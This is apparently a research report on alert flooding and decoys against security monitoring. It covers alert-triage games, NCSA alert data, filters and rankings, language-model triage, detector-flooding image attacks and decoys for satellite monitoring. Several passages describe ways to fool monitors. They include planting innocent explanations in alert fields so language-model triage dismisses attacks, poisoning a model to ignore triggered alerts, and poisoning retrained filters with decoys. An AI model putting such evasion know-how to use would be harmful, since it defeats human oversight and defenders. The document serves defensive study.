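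The method, called adversarial reinforcement learning, starts with a few simple policies for each side and calculates each side's best mix, meaning the probability with which it should use each policy. A neural network then learns the attacker's best reply to the defender's mix by trial and error, and another learns the defender's best reply to the attacker's. The program adds both replies to the collection and recalculates the mixes. It stops when neither side can gain much from a new reply, which usually took fewer than 15 rounds. The defender ends up with a set of policies to draw from at random. Each policy sets the share of the budget to spend on each type of alert, based on how many alerts of each type are waiting.

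Tong and colleagues tested this with Suricata, a free intrusion detection system, on CICIDS2017, a public set of recorded attacks and simulated office traffic. The recording involved only ten ordinary computers, so they multiplied the false alerts by 100 to imitate a larger network. This gave about 92,000 false alerts every half hour. In the main test, the defender could examine 1,000 of them. Their method did 50% better than dividing this budget equally among alert types, which itself did much better than following Suricata's built-in priorities.

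The published counts suggest why the built-in priorities failed so badly. Two of the seven alert types in the test, attempts to gain a user's privileges and possible violations of corporate privacy, shared the highest priority and together produced about 48,100 false alerts per half hour. A team that followed the ranking would spend all 1,000 inspections on these two types and never reach the other five. Four of the seven attacks raised no alert of either type, so an attacker could use any of those four without risk of detection.

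Another type, for potentially bad traffic, had only about 1,600 false alerts, and an attack on a web application added six real ones. If the team examined 600 alerts of this type at random, it would open at least one of the six about 94% of the time. In the model, opening one of them is enough to detect the attack. In practice, analysts sometimes dismiss a real alert after opening it, so the actual losses would be higher under any of these policies.

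The method was fairly robust to wrong guesses about the attacker. Over- or underestimating the attacker's budget increased the loss by only about 5%. The trained policy also did better than the alternatives against simpler attackers, who spread their effort evenly or always chose the most damaging attacks they could afford.

The second test used 284,807 credit card transactions, fewer than 500 of them fraudulent. The trained policy typically beat the other methods by at least 25% when the defender knew the attacker's abilities. The earlier methods of Laszka and Yan sometimes did worse than an equal division, and Tong and colleagues attribute this to the methods planning for only one period at a time. But against an attacker who simply chose the most damaging fraud, Yan's method beat the trained policy by 8% or 13%, depending on the defender's budget. Preparing for a clever attacker can therefore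 weaken the defense against a less clever one. Tong and colleagues answer that a cleverer attacker could make Yan's method perform nearly 18% worse when the defender's budget is large, while their own method held up well.

Chavali, Gupta and Saxena (2022), in *SAC-AP*, kept this game but replaced the learning algorithm. Their algorithm rewards a policy for staying partly random as well as for reducing losses, so that it doesn't settle too early on one way of playing. They report losses up to 30% lower than with Tong and colleagues' algorithm on the same two kinds of data.

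### Whether these methods would survive a flood

The attackers in these games choose which attacks to make, but they can't send false alerts just to waste the defender's time. Tong and colleagues assume that the defender knows how many false alerts normal activity produces, and they estimate this number from past records. They note that a defender worried that someone might manipulate these records could use more robust statistics. That would help against gradual manipulation beforehand, but not against a flood that began on the day of the attack.

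In the web application example, suppose the attacker adds 16,000 induced alerts of the same type. The team's 600 inspections would then find at least one of the six real alerts about 19% of the time instead of 94%. A trained policy would detect the jump and could reallocate inspections, but it was not trained on such jumps, so its response is hard to predict. Inspecting more alerts of the flooded type may be what the attacker wants, and inspecting fewer makes the real alerts less likely to be found. The obvious next step would be to let the attacker in the game devote resources to feints, as Huang and Zhu do, and train the defender against that.

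Few studies of automated triage include an adversary. Ndichu and colleagues reviewed 87 core studies of AI methods for screening alerts and found persistent gaps in research on how well these methods withstand attack. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), which tests language models as triage tools, concludes that a proper evaluation needs an adaptive attacker with a fixed number of attempts to probe the system.

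Even so, random selection always leaves some chance that somebody examines the real alert during a flood. To halve that chance, the flooder must roughly double the number of alerts of that type. With a fixed ranking, the chance drops to zero as soon as higher-ranked decoys fill the team's day. This difference matters most against an attacker who has to succeed repeatedly. If each attack has a 5% chance of detection, a thief who strikes 14 times has a slightly better than even chance of being caught at least once.

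Random selection also finds far fewer real alerts than a good ranking does when nobody is manipulating the ranking. In the test by Uetz and colleagues, the top tenth of the ranked list contained 43 of the 44 real alerts, while a random tenth would have contained about four. As a compromise, a team could follow the ranking for most of the day and spend a tenth of its time on alerts drawn at random from the rest. In that dataset, each low-ranked alert would have about a 1% chance of selection. The team would nearly always miss an attack that raised a single low-ranked alert, but it would have about a 42% chance of opening at least one alert from an attack that raised 50 of them.

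## A supercomputing centre's alerts and the machines that now sort them

Most tests of triage use simulated traffic or planted attacks, so they can't show what a working team receives. The National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) at the University of Illinois provides better evidence. It runs supercomputers for scientists and supports some government and military work. Nine people handle security for its thousands of servers and more than 17,000 active users.

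In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed 115.6 million alerts that the centre's network monitoring software raised between April 2018 and July 2022. The software raised about 134,000 alerts a day until August 2020 and about 25,000 a day from December 2020, by which time the centre had tuned its rules to reduce the number. The researchers worked with the centre's analysts to find out what had caused the alerts in the later period.

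| Cause | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attack | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Failed attack attempt | 3,948,645 | 27% |
| Correct alert with a harmless explanation | 7,057,012 | 49% |
| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 24% |

A single intrusion caused 1,101 of the 1,114 real alerts. Without it, the share of alerts that came from known successful attacks would have been below 0.0001%, rather than 0.01%. The unknown group may contain attacks that the team missed.

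The centre caused much of the noise itself. Companies it had hired to test its security set off 2.7 million alerts, nearly a fifth of the total, and faults in the logging software set off another 2.6 million. The most persistent "attacker", active on 573 days, was a scanner a member of the security team had set up without documenting it.

The one noisy intrusion began at 3:42 a.m. on 10 November 2021, when someone connected to a database server through an account that had no password. The break-in raised no alert. Two minutes later the intruder used the server to scan other networks, which raised the first alert. An analyst noticed and cut the server off at 7:11. The server raised 1,100 alerts in four hours, compared with 0.14 for the average machine on the network, so the volume made the intrusion easier to spot. An attacker trying to flood the system would do better to spread decoys over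 many machines.

Four of the 11 successful attacks between 2018 and 2022 raised no relevant network alert, so better sorting of network alerts could not have helped with them. Account owners noticed two of the four, and other people or tools found the rest. The data doesn't include alerts from software on the individual machines.

Some attacks in the centre's older incident reports, mostly from before 2011, went undiscovered for a long time. Yang and colleagues found that one reason was DDoS attacks launched to distract the security team, though they don't say how many there were. The centre was also short of staff and kept poor logs in those years, which probably contributed to the delays.

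### Automatic blocking and rare patterns

In 2020 the centre began blocking some attackers automatically. When an alert matches a pattern the team trusts, such as one address scanning many machines, a router discards further traffic from that address. The system handled 44.9% of the later alerts without an analyst, though well over a third of those had harmless explanations.

That still left about 13,800 alerts a day. If all nine team members spent eight hours every day on alerts, they would have 19 seconds for each. Blocking also works only until an attacker changes address, and about three quarters of the blocked attackers' addresses were active for just one day.

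Yang and colleagues then looked for features that distinguished the real attacks. They ranked the types of alert by rarity, gave rarer types more points, and added up the points for each type a machine had raised on a given day. All three attacks with enough data to test stood out clearly from ordinary machines.

Three attacks are too few to establish that the method works. The score combines how rare the alerts are with how many different types occur together, and when Uetz and colleagues tested the two separately, only variety did better than chance. But one of the three NCSA attacks raised only a single alert, so rarity must have identified that one. The alert came from a rule the team had added after missing a similar attack, in which an intruder used the centre's computers to mine cryptocurrency.

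### Filtering alerts before anyone sees them

Ndichu and colleagues divide machine triage into four stages: filtering, ranking, grouping, and assistance from language models. A filter removes alerts that are very probably harmless. Developers usually train it on analysts' past decisions, then set its threshold to remove as many alerts as possible while losing few real ones. In working systems, the usual limit on this loss is about 2% of real alerts.

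DeepCASE, a well-known filter, assesses each alert using the alerts that preceded it on the same machine. A neural network estimates which earlier alerts matter, and the program groups similar sequences. Analysts check a sample from each group, and the whole group takes the label of the riskiest sequence they find. The program then labels new alerts that fit an existing group. In its original evaluation, DeepCASE reduced analysts' workload by about 90%.

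In *On the Effect of Ruleset Tuning and Data Imbalance*, Teuwen, Baggen and colleagues (2025) tested DeepCASE on 24.5 million alerts from an educational institution. No real incident had occurred, so they replayed ten attacks, which added 616 alerts, or about one in 40,000. DeepCASE classified alerts less accurately when attack alerts were this rare, and its explanations became less reliable. Switching off noisy rules first improved both the accuracy and the explanations.

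The researchers copied some of the attack alerts into the training data, so their results don't show how well DeepCASE would do in normal use. But the comparison suggests that a flood could harm a filter just by making real alerts rarer. DeepCASE also passes an alert to an analyst when its type is new or its sequence fits no group, so a flooder who produced enough unfamiliar sequences could send decoys to the analysts.

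In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) gave 12 full-time analysts at a European security operations centre six cases based on the centre's own alerts. The analysts made the right decision 83% of the time, but only 39% of their explanations identified the actual cause. A filter trained on such decisions would learn from a wrong label about one time in six, which would limit its accuracy.

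### Ranking the alerts that remain

In their September 2026 test of risk-based alerting, Uetz and colleagues compared five clues for ranking alerts across eight datasets. The score in the table is the probability that a randomly chosen real alert ranks above a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Ranking method | Average score |
|---|---|
| All five clues combined | 0.92 |
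| Number of different rules that fired within an hour | 0.87 |
| Number of alerts within a minute | 0.81 |
| Severity label on the rule | 0.72 |
| Irregular timing over a day | 0.57 |
| Rarity over a day | 0.48 |
| All five clues, using only earlier alerts | 0.75 |

Sorting by the combination works much better than sorting by severity alone. In one dataset, where 3% of alerts were real, it put 50 of the 51 real alerts in the top tenth of the list, compared with about eight when sorting by severity.

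The best version uses what happened both before and after an alert, so it waits about half an hour before giving a score. That delay is short for an intrusion that lasts weeks, but it may be too long to stop a fraudulent wire transfer. A team that has to act sooner would have only the earlier alerts to go on, and with those the ranking was barely better than severity, as the last row shows. Seven of the eight datasets came from test networks with simulated users, although the ranking did just as well on the one from a real company.

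### Grouping alerts into incidents

An intrusion may raise one alert for a phishing email, another for an odd login and a third for a large upload, none of them alarming alone. Grouping software links alerts that share a user, machine or file, so an analyst can open one incident instead of many alerts.

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* measured the benefit in a simulation modelled on Google's published descriptions of its infrastructure. With a limit of ten false alerts a day, the detection rate for attacks that crossed several systems rose from 62% to 81% when suspicion about one account or machine also raised the risk scores of those linked to it. But the simulation had complete logs and identity records, and on real login records from a single source, the same family of methods found the test attackers within that limit only once.

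Microsoft ranks incidents in this form for tens of thousands of customers. Freitas, Gharib and Magenheim (2026), in *Adaptive Incident Prioritization for Security Operations at Scale*, published in July, explain how. The software breaks each incident into components, such as the rule that fired, the attack technique, and whether an important machine was involved. It then adds up the components' scores:

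component score = rarity × 3f ÷ (f + 1 + L)

Here f is the number of times the component appears in the incident, and L is the incident's length compared with the average. Rarity is the logarithm of the total number of incidents divided by the number that contain the component, and Microsoft's security researchers can adjust it by hand. In an incident of average length, a component that appears once counts as 1 times its rarity, and one that appears ten times counts as 2.5 times its rarity. The multiplier can never exceed 3, so a flooder gains very little by sending the same alert thousands of times.

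To test the ranking, security experts went through the full queues of 1,000 customers and chose the incidents that most needed attention. The software's top ten contained 92.8% of the experts' top ten, compared with 52.1% for sorting by severity and 13.7% for sorting by time. Without the hand adjustments, the software's figure was 79.3%. The reviewers didn't see the software's scores, but they may well share the views of the researchers who made the adjustments. The test also measures agreement about what to examine first, not the number of attacks stopped.

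### Investigation by language models

A language model can read an alert and the records behind it, then decide whether to close it or pass it to an analyst. *CORTEX* (2025) divides this work among several models with roles like those of human analysts. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) compares five ways of organising a model's reasoning on a benchmark where the model starts with one alert and searches a live log system for evidence.

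In the simulated cloud network, language models removed 90% of the false alerts they were given. They also dismissed 31% to 44% of the attacks, and they dismissed more when the attacker wrote an innocent explanation into a field that the models would read. Such models are good at filtering out false alerts, but it is unsafe to let them make the final decision about which alerts to dismiss.

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* therefore recommends limiting what the model may decide. Alerts with a risk score of 0.9 or more go directly to analysts, and the model may close others only if it is at least 90% confident. With Google's Gemini 4 in this role, the complete system passed 61% of attacks to analysts, along with 5.8 false alerts a day. Four in five detected attacks reached analysts regardless of the model's output. The model sent analysts all 25 attacks left to its judgement,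 and an attacker who kept adapting the cover stories failed to hide any of the seven attacks they targeted.

The results were weaker on three new simulated networks, where the system kept 57% of attacks and the model wrongly dismissed four. The system detected only 17% of attacks of types it had not been tuned on. Limiting the model's authority reduces the damage from its mistakes but can't recover attacks that the earlier stages miss.

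### How few of these methods have faced real alerts or attackers

Ndichu and colleagues found that only nine of the 87 core studies in their May 2026 survey used real operational data.

| Stage | Core studies | Using real operational data |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 11 | 5 |
| Ranking | 26 | 2 |
| Grouping | 30 | 0 |
| Language models | 20 | 2 |

One of the nine is the NCSA study, which measured the problem without testing a remedy. The two on language models are Microsoft's evaluation of its own product and a study of 45 analysts who used GPT-4 at work. Those analysts asked it 3,090 questions in ten months, about seven each per month, mainly to understand what they were looking at rather than to have it make decisions. The survey closed before the 2026 papers on risk-based alerting and Microsoft's ranking appeared. Both papers used at least some real data.

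R-CAID is one of the few systems in the survey that researchers have tested against an attacker who adapts. It links each event on a computer to its original cause, which an intruder can't change afterwards. On the same scale as the ranking scores above, it scored 0.99 against ordinary attacks and 0.94 against an attacker who knew how it worked. This suggests that a carefully designed detector can resist evasion, though not necessarily flooding.

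### How a flood can teach a filter to ignore an attack

Long before they used machine learning, analysts suppressed alerts by adding exceptions to noisy rules. In *The Exclusion Ratchet*, Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026) traced nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of detection rules. Its maintainers added exceptions 1,642 times and removed them 304 times. An estimated 87% of exceptions were still in force after three years. Exceptions lasted about as long even when no other rule in the collection covered the same attack technique.

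Attackers can often qualify for these exceptions. Of the exceptions based on a file's path, 64% would exempt any program with the right file name, even if it had no special privileges. The maintainers were responding to ordinary noise, but an attacker could create the noise deliberately, as Patton and colleagues suggested in 2001.

A filter trained on dismissed alerts can make the same mistake automatically. For example, a filter might close an alert if fewer than one in 500 similar past alerts were real. If two of the last 200 were real, it passes the next one on. An attacker could then trigger 1,000 harmless imitations over a month, and analysts would correctly dismiss them all. The history now contains two real alerts in 1,200, so after retraining the filter closes the next one, even if it comes from a real attack. This takes only about 33 decoys a day, which would hardly stand out at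 a centre that receives 25,000 alerts.

Checking a sample of the closed alerts wouldn't reveal the problem, because those alerts are harmless until the attack begins. Always sending some kinds of alert to a person would be safer. Limiting how much any one source can influence the training data would also help, although an attacker with many addresses could get around the limit.

Some systems discount frequent alerts without any training. The version recommended in the simulated cloud network divides a detector's weight by 1 + f/10, where f is the number of times its rule fires per day. Ten firings a day halve the weight, and 1,000 reduce it to about 1%. A flooder could spread decoys over many machines, so that no machine looked suspicious, and then carry out a real attack that triggers the same rule.

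Microsoft's ranking has a similar weakness, which Freitas and colleagues acknowledge. It calculates rarity from the past 30 days of incidents, so an attacker could make a telltale component look common. If only ten of a million incidents contained a component, adding it to 10,000 more would cut its rarity score from 11.4 to 4.6. That takes far more work than misleading one organisation's filter, because the data comes from many customers. Microsoft also monitors sudden changes and can go back to an earlier version.

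The formula may also let an attacker hide a real alert inside a long incident. If the software grouped enough decoys with a real attack to make the incident 50 times the average length, evidence that appeared once would count for about 0.06 instead of 1. Common decoys might not add enough points to offset this, so the incident could rank lower. This follows from the published formula, but Freitas and colleagues did not test it.

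Nobody seems to have tested a working filter directly by feeding it decoys through several rounds of retraining and then launching a real attack. The closest evidence comes from a small language model in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*. After ordinary training on labelled alerts, the model closed 36% of attack alerts of types it had not seen before. Reinforcement learning raised this to between 43% and 86% across six runs, whereas a second round of ordinary training lowered it to 13%. Training can therefore make a model dismiss too many attacks even when nobody is manipulating it, depending on the method.

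Someone with access to the training process wouldn't need to flood the system. *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* (2025) describes a model deliberately trained to dismiss alerts containing a certain piece of text.

### Using up a language model's time and money

A flood of alerts is expensive for a defender who sorts them with a language model, because the model takes much longer over each alert than a simple filter does. In the simulated cloud network, it took between 0.9 and 6 seconds per alert. To keep up with the 250 alerts a second that Stick could produce in 2001, a defender would have to run 225 to 1,500 requests at once. At an assumed price of one cent per alert, an hour of this would cost $9,000, while the sender would need only a slow internet connection. A model that searches the logs for evidence would cost more, because each investigation takes several steps.

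If a defender sets a spending limit, an attacker can use it up by flooding the system with alerts. A real alert that arrives after that has to wait or get a cheaper check.

The usual answer is to put stages that need less computation first. Alert throttling and grouping can remove most repeats, and Ndichu and colleagues recommend using language models only for alerts that are important or uncertain. These measures would stop a crude flood, but a careful attacker would make the decoys look important or uncertain.

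How well such systems would handle deliberate flooding is unknown. No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have deliberately exhausted a triage model's budget, and studies of language models in this field rarely report how long the models take.

### Whether machine capacity can grow with a flood

The best argument for machine triage is that software works as well at night as during the day, and a defender can run more copies of it when alerts increase. At the NCSA, more attacks began outside working hours than during them, but the team discovered most attacks during the day, with a peak between 8 and 10 a.m. Monday was the most common day for discoveries and Sunday the least common. Software could at least move a night-time intrusion to the top of the list before the full team arrives.

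Capacity is no longer much of a problem for the stages that need less computing power. The ranking method of Uetz and colleagues handled 413 alerts a second on a single thread of a desktop computer, faster than Stick could send them. At that rate, it could rank a day's alerts from the NCSA's busier period in under six minutes. Microsoft's system, which runs on a much larger scale, takes a median of five seconds to update an incident's score. Large incidents and sudden bursts slow it, but 95% of updates finish within 92 seconds.

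More computers don't make the sorting more accurate. When the simulated cloud network grew tenfold, the detection rate within a limit of ten false alerts a day fell by half, because the analysts could read no more alerts than before. Copies of one model are also likely to make the same mistakes, so a decoy that fools one will probably fool them all, whereas a second analyst might notice what the first one missed.

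By the simulation's figures, a model facing 1,000 decoys and one real alert would pass about 100 of the decoys to the analysts. If the team examined 20 alerts an hour, it would finish in about five hours instead of 50. But the model would have a 31% to 44% chance of dismissing the real alert. That risk could be worth taking if the intruder will copy files tomorrow, but not if the intruder will stay in the network for months, because analysts checking every alert would reach the real one within about 50 hours. Decoys designed to look like real attacks would probably get past the model more often than ordinary false alerts do.

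Machines can save more time if they act before a person examines the alert. Yang and colleagues suggest that software could contain an attack at night and leave the investigation until analysts are available. An automatic block might have stopped the database intruder within minutes of the first alert at 3:44 a.m., instead of at 7:11. The centre has since added a blocking rule based on that case.

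However, a flooder could also exploit automatic blocking. The NCSA's network is open to researchers at other institutions, so decoys that appeared to come from a collaborator could lead the software to cut off a legitimate user. Checking that a connection is genuine makes this harder, and a temporary block that an analyst reviews in the morning would limit the harm of a mistake.

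## Image detectors made to report objects that are not there

An agreement on AI data centres might rely on satellite monitoring, which would need software to search the images because people can't look at all of them. Researchers have made such software report thousands of objects that don't exist, but nearly all of their experiments altered image files. A monitored state usually can't do that, because the monitor owns the camera, but the state can change what the camera sees.

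### How a detector gets down to one box per object

An object detector is a neural network that draws a box around each object in an image and labels it. It starts with a large, fixed number of candidate boxes and discards nearly all of them. YOLO-v3, a widely used detector, lays three grids over the image, with 13, 26 and 52 cells on a side, and proposes three boxes for each cell:

3 × (13² + 26² + 52²) = 10,647 boxes

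Each box has a position, a size, and scores for how likely it is to contain an object and what type of object it is. The detector drops boxes that score below a threshold. Several of the remaining boxes usually surround the same object, so a final step, called non-maximum suppression, removes the duplicates. It keeps the highest-scoring box, discards every box of the same type that overlaps it too much, and repeats this with the boxes that are left.

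The overlap is the area two boxes share, divided by the total area they cover. Suppose two boxes around a car each measure 10 by 10 pixels, and one lies 2 pixels to the right of the other. They share 80 pixels and cover 120, so the overlap is 67%. If the limit is 45%, the detector discards the lower-scoring box. But if both boxes shrink to 2 by 2 pixels around the same centres, they no longer overlap, and the detector reports two cars.

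An attacker can alter an image so that thousands of candidate boxes score above the detector's threshold and become very small. Smaller boxes overlap less, so the detector's last step, which removes overlapping boxes, keeps most of them. That step also takes more work, because n boxes that don't overlap require n(n − 1) ÷ 2 comparisons, or 3,160 for 80 boxes and about 184 million for 19,200.

### Daedalus and Phantom Sponges

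Wang, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Daedalus*, used this weakness to produce false detections. They made small changes to photographs from COCO, a public collection of everyday scenes, and ran YOLO-v3 on them. The detector reported 812 objects in 100 unaltered images, about eight per image, and 286,469 in the altered versions, nearly 2,900 per image. In the strongest attacks, 99.9% of the reported boxes were false. The paper calls this figure the false positive rate, but it is the false-alert share. The attacks also made the detector worse at finding the real objects. Its mean average precision, a standard measure of accuracy, fell from between 45% and 59% to below 18%, and to zero in all but the mildest attacks.

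The attack required full access to the detector's internal parameters, and altering one image took an average of 22 minutes on a graphics processor. To reach detectors they couldn't inspect, Wang and colleagues made images that worked on three popular models at once: YOLO-v3, SSD and RetinaNet. Of the 1,696 object detection projects they found on GitHub, 55% used these models. Many of the projects also reused the same published parameters. The 55% figure doesn't measure how many projects the images would have fooled.

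In *Phantom Sponges*, Shapira, Zolfi and colleagues (2022) aimed to slow the detector down. They made a single pattern that an attacker could add to every frame of a video, instead of altering each image separately. They tested it on versions 3, 4 and 5 of YOLO, using three collections of road images and a general one. The table shows results for a small version of YOLOv5 on one of the road collections.

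| | Unaltered images | Milder pattern | Strongest pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes reaching the last step | 80 | 9,000 | 19,200 |
| Time for the last step | 2.2 ms | 13 ms | 37.1 ms |
| Original objects still detected | 100% | 77% | 18% |

The strongest pattern could require up to 58,000 times as many comparisons, but the last step took only 17 times as long, presumably because a graphics processor makes many comparisons at once. On video clips, the whole detector slowed from about 40 frames a second to 16 (24.7 to 62.2 milliseconds per frame).

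A pattern made for YOLOv5 had no effect on the two older versions, but a pattern made for all three worked on each of them. The attacker therefore needs access to either the target model or a set of likely models that includes it.

A delay of this size could be dangerous in a self-driving car but would hardly matter to someone searching satellite images. At those speeds, a computer would process 100,000 images in 104 minutes instead of 41. False detections would be a bigger problem, but an analyst who saw 2,900 of them in one image would easily recognise them as false and could search that image by eye instead of checking each alert. Adding two or three believable objects to each of many images would take up more of the analysts' time, but neither experiment tried this.

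### How the attacks fared in later tests

In *Latency NMS Attacks*, Monteuuis and colleagues (2025) tested both attacks and two later ones on 15 YOLO models. None of the attacks built for one YOLO model worked on other versions or sizes. The fixed patterns also failed on images from another collection, even when both collections showed roads. They conclude that the attacks are "just fantasy" in their current form, because the systems using the detector could tolerate the delays.

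*Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks that slow down neural networks, notes that the finding about delays is partly a calculation. Monteuuis and colleagues timed the last step with artificial boxes on seven kinds of hardware, then worked out how many boxes an attack would need. On graphics processors, no attack could produce enough boxes to cause a delay of a tenth of a second, but on ordinary processors YOLOv5 could still take two seconds. The survey also describes a later method that put "ghost" objects into images without any knowledge of the target model, so keeping a model secret is not a complete defence. The method worked on several common detectors and on Google's commercial image service, and each image cost less than a dollar to make.

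Some newer detectors learn to produce a single box per object and have no separate step for removing duplicates. In *TrackFlood*, Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026) attacked three of them by changing each pixel by at most 8 of 256 brightness levels, too little to see. The detectors took no longer than before but reported false objects. The average number of detections per frame rose from 22.8 to 65.4 for RT-DETR, from 5.9 to 14.2 for YOLOv10, and from 6.0 to 9.1 for YOLO26. The attack instead slowed the next program in the chain, which follows objects from one frame to the next. With larger changes to the pixels, one combination of detector and tracking program ran 13.5 times slower and missed every deadline. The attacker again needed access to the full model and the ability to alter each frame.

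### What the defences cost in missed objects

The simplest defence is to cap the number of objects a detector may report. In the software that Monteuuis and colleagues used, the default cap is 300 per image, whereas the original attacks had been tested with a cap of 30,000. With the default cap, the attacks still produced between 152 and 300 detections. With a cap of 10, they produced six to eight, but the average number of detections in unaltered images also fell, from six to five.

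A cap removes many more of a detector's usual detections in crowded scenes. The *TrackFlood* experiments measured how many remained when no attack was under way.

| Detector | Cap per frame | Usual detections kept |
|---|---|---|
| RT-DETR | 40 | 97% |
| RT-DETR | 20 | 70% |
| RT-DETR | 10 | 42% |
| YOLO26 | 10 | 95% |
| YOLO26 | 5 | 67% |

For RT-DETR, the cap of 10 boxes per image reduced the slowdown from 8% to 1% but discarded 58% of the detections. Some of those may have been false, since the researchers didn't check whether each box was correct. A cap keeps the highest-scoring boxes, so an attacker who knows about it could try to make false objects outscore real ones. A monitor could instead send any image that reaches the cap to an analyst, which would keep real objects from being dropped unnoticed but would take up analysts' time.

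Raising the score threshold doesn't solve the problem either. *TrackFlood* cites earlier work in which a higher threshold failed to stop an attack called SlowTrack and made the detector miss more real objects.

Wang, Li and colleagues tried two other defences against Daedalus. Discarding very small boxes made almost no difference. Cleaning the image with a second neural network helped slightly, but at least 60% of the boxes were still false.

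Training the detector on attacked images seems more promising. Wang et al. (2025), in *Can't Slow Me Down*, used this method to restore a small on-board computer's speed from 13 frames a second under attack to 43. Improving accuracy on attacked images this way generally reduces accuracy on ordinary ones. The training also prepares the detector only for attacks similar to those it has seen, so a new kind of pattern might still work.

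### Altering the file and altering the scene

Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, distinguish between altering an image file and altering the scene itself. Someone with access to the file can set every pixel exactly, including pixels that show the sky or a neighbour's land, while someone working in the scene can change only the surfaces they control, and the result has to survive printing, lighting, distance and the camera. The paper treats results from altered files as showing what is possible when the alteration does not have to pass through a camera.

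A monitored state would have to tamper with the camera, its software or the link that carries the images to alter a file. This is much more plausible with a camera at the state's own site than with another country's satellite, so images from on-site cameras need protection against tampering even if the detector is excellent.

A few experiments have made detectors report false objects by changing a real scene, all at close range or from street level. Wang, Li and colleagues printed the Daedalus pattern as a poster and filmed it indoors. The largest poster worked from up to 1.8 metres away, but only if the camera was within about 20 degrees of straight on horizontally and 12 degrees vertically.

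Muller, Song and colleagues, in *Investigating Physical Latency Attacks against Camera-based Perception*, projected light into the scene instead. According to the survey by Gu, Gao and colleagues, this made the detector report about six times as many objects as usual and caused delays of up to 8.1 seconds. This experiment is the best evidence that an attacker can flood a detector without altering the image file. But most satellites that take ordinary photographs need daylight, and a projector would have trouble competing with sunlight on a roof or a field.

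### Overhead experiments have tested hiding

Research on physical patterns seen from above has concentrated on hiding objects. Lian and colleagues (2022) tried to hide aircraft with printed patches in *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection*. In *Contextual adversarial attack against aerial detection in the physical world*, Lian, Wang and colleagues (2023) placed patterns in the background rather than over the object, and tested them on scale models. None of the overhead trials described here tested whether a pattern could make a detector report objects that weren't there. They show how well a pattern keeps working when photographed from above, but a pattern that hides objects may behave quite differently from one that causes false detections.

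Tests on altered image files are a poor guide to which pattern will work outdoors. Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, put printed patterns on and around real cars. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) compares new tests on altered image files with physical results credited to Du and colleagues. In the altered images, strips around the car worked best, cutting the detector's confidence that an object was there by 86%, compared with 73% for a pattern on the roof. In photographs of a side street from about 40 metres up, roof patterns worked better, cutting confidence by 66% to 80%, while strips around the car cut it by 57% in one trial and 25% in another.

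Lighting and weather also affected the results. In a car park photographed from 60 metres, a roof pattern cut the detector's confidence by 79% in a trial in the shade but by only 25% in one in the sun. Woo and Lee digitally simulated rain, fog, snow and other changes. The best pattern still cut confidence by 78%, but the simulated weather also reduced the detector's mean average precision from 56% to 34% when there was no pattern.

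Part of the effect comes from covering the car. In Woo and Lee's files, a carefully designed roof pattern reduced mean average precision from 56% to 6%, but a random pattern of the same size reduced it to 20%. Shrestha and colleagues found the same problem in simulated drone images, where their designed decal hid vehicles from four object detectors at most 2.6 percentage points more often than an ordinary decal of the same size.

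The decal worked better against a program that labels every pixel in the image, but only from close up and almost directly overhead.

| Condition in the simulation | Vehicles hidden |
|---|---|
| Camera within 10° of straight down | 29% |
| 30° to 40° | 7% |
| More than 60° | 0% |
| Altitude 19–30 m, camera nearly overhead | 69% |
| Altitude 50–63 m, camera nearly overhead | 4% |

Time of day made less difference, with success between 11% and 17%. Shrestha and colleagues then printed the decal, stuck it on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed them from distances scaled to match the simulation. It failed in all 21 trials within the simulated range of altitudes, which is consistent with a true success rate of up to 13%. If the decal worked 12% of the time, as it did in simulated near-overhead views, it would still fail 21 times in a row about 7% of the time. Hartnett and colleagues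 also tested printed patches in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022) and concluded, according to Shrestha and colleagues, that such attacks are much harder from overhead than in the settings earlier work had considered.

Resolution explains part of the difficulty. Shrestha and colleagues used a decal 2 metres wide and images with 5.6 centimetres per pixel, so the decal was about 36 pixels across. In a satellite image with 30 centimetres per pixel, it would be about 7 pixels across, too few for a detailed pattern. However, a state could paint a much larger pattern. One covering a roof 200 metres long would span more than 600 pixels in the same satellite image. These trials did not test whether a pattern of that size could fill an image with false objects, and its maker would still need to know which detector the monitor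 used.

### Decoy objects

A single pattern can also work as a decoy. *DPatch* (2018) reported an experiment in which a small patch added to image files made the detector report the patch and ignore the real objects around it. This creates only one false alert per image, but it achieves a flooder's goal of keeping real objects from being reported.

Solid decoys, such as the inflatable tanks that armies have used since the Second World War, avoid many of the problems with printed patterns. A full-size dummy lorry has roughly the right shape from every angle and in most weather, and its builder doesn't need to know anything about the detector. Raising the detector's threshold probably wouldn't screen out a good dummy, and an analyst might have to ask for another image to tell it from a real lorry.

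A different sensor may expose a decoy. A thermal camera could show that a supposedly running machine is cold, and radar might distinguish fabric from metal. A state could respond by adding heaters and metal sheeting, but each would make the decoys more expensive. These points are inferred from how the sensors work, since the overhead trials described here used ordinary cameras and no solid decoys.

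A flooder who can alter the image file can produce thousands of false objects with little more effort than one. Physical decoys take more work, because somebody has to build, transport and place each one, possibly in view of a satellite. But a few dozen convincing decoys might overwhelm a monitor with few analysts, especially if checking each one requires a new image or a site visit.

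## The nuclear test-ban monitoring centre

The International Data Centre in Vienna has monitored the world for nuclear explosions for about 25 years. Its software lists possible events, and its analysts check them. The centre belongs to the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), which is preparing to verify a 1996 treaty banning all nuclear explosions. The treaty is not yet in force because several of the 44 countries that must ratify it first have not, but the monitoring network is nearly complete. Its stations record ground motion, sound in the oceans, low-frequency sound in the air (infrasound), and radioactive particles and gases.

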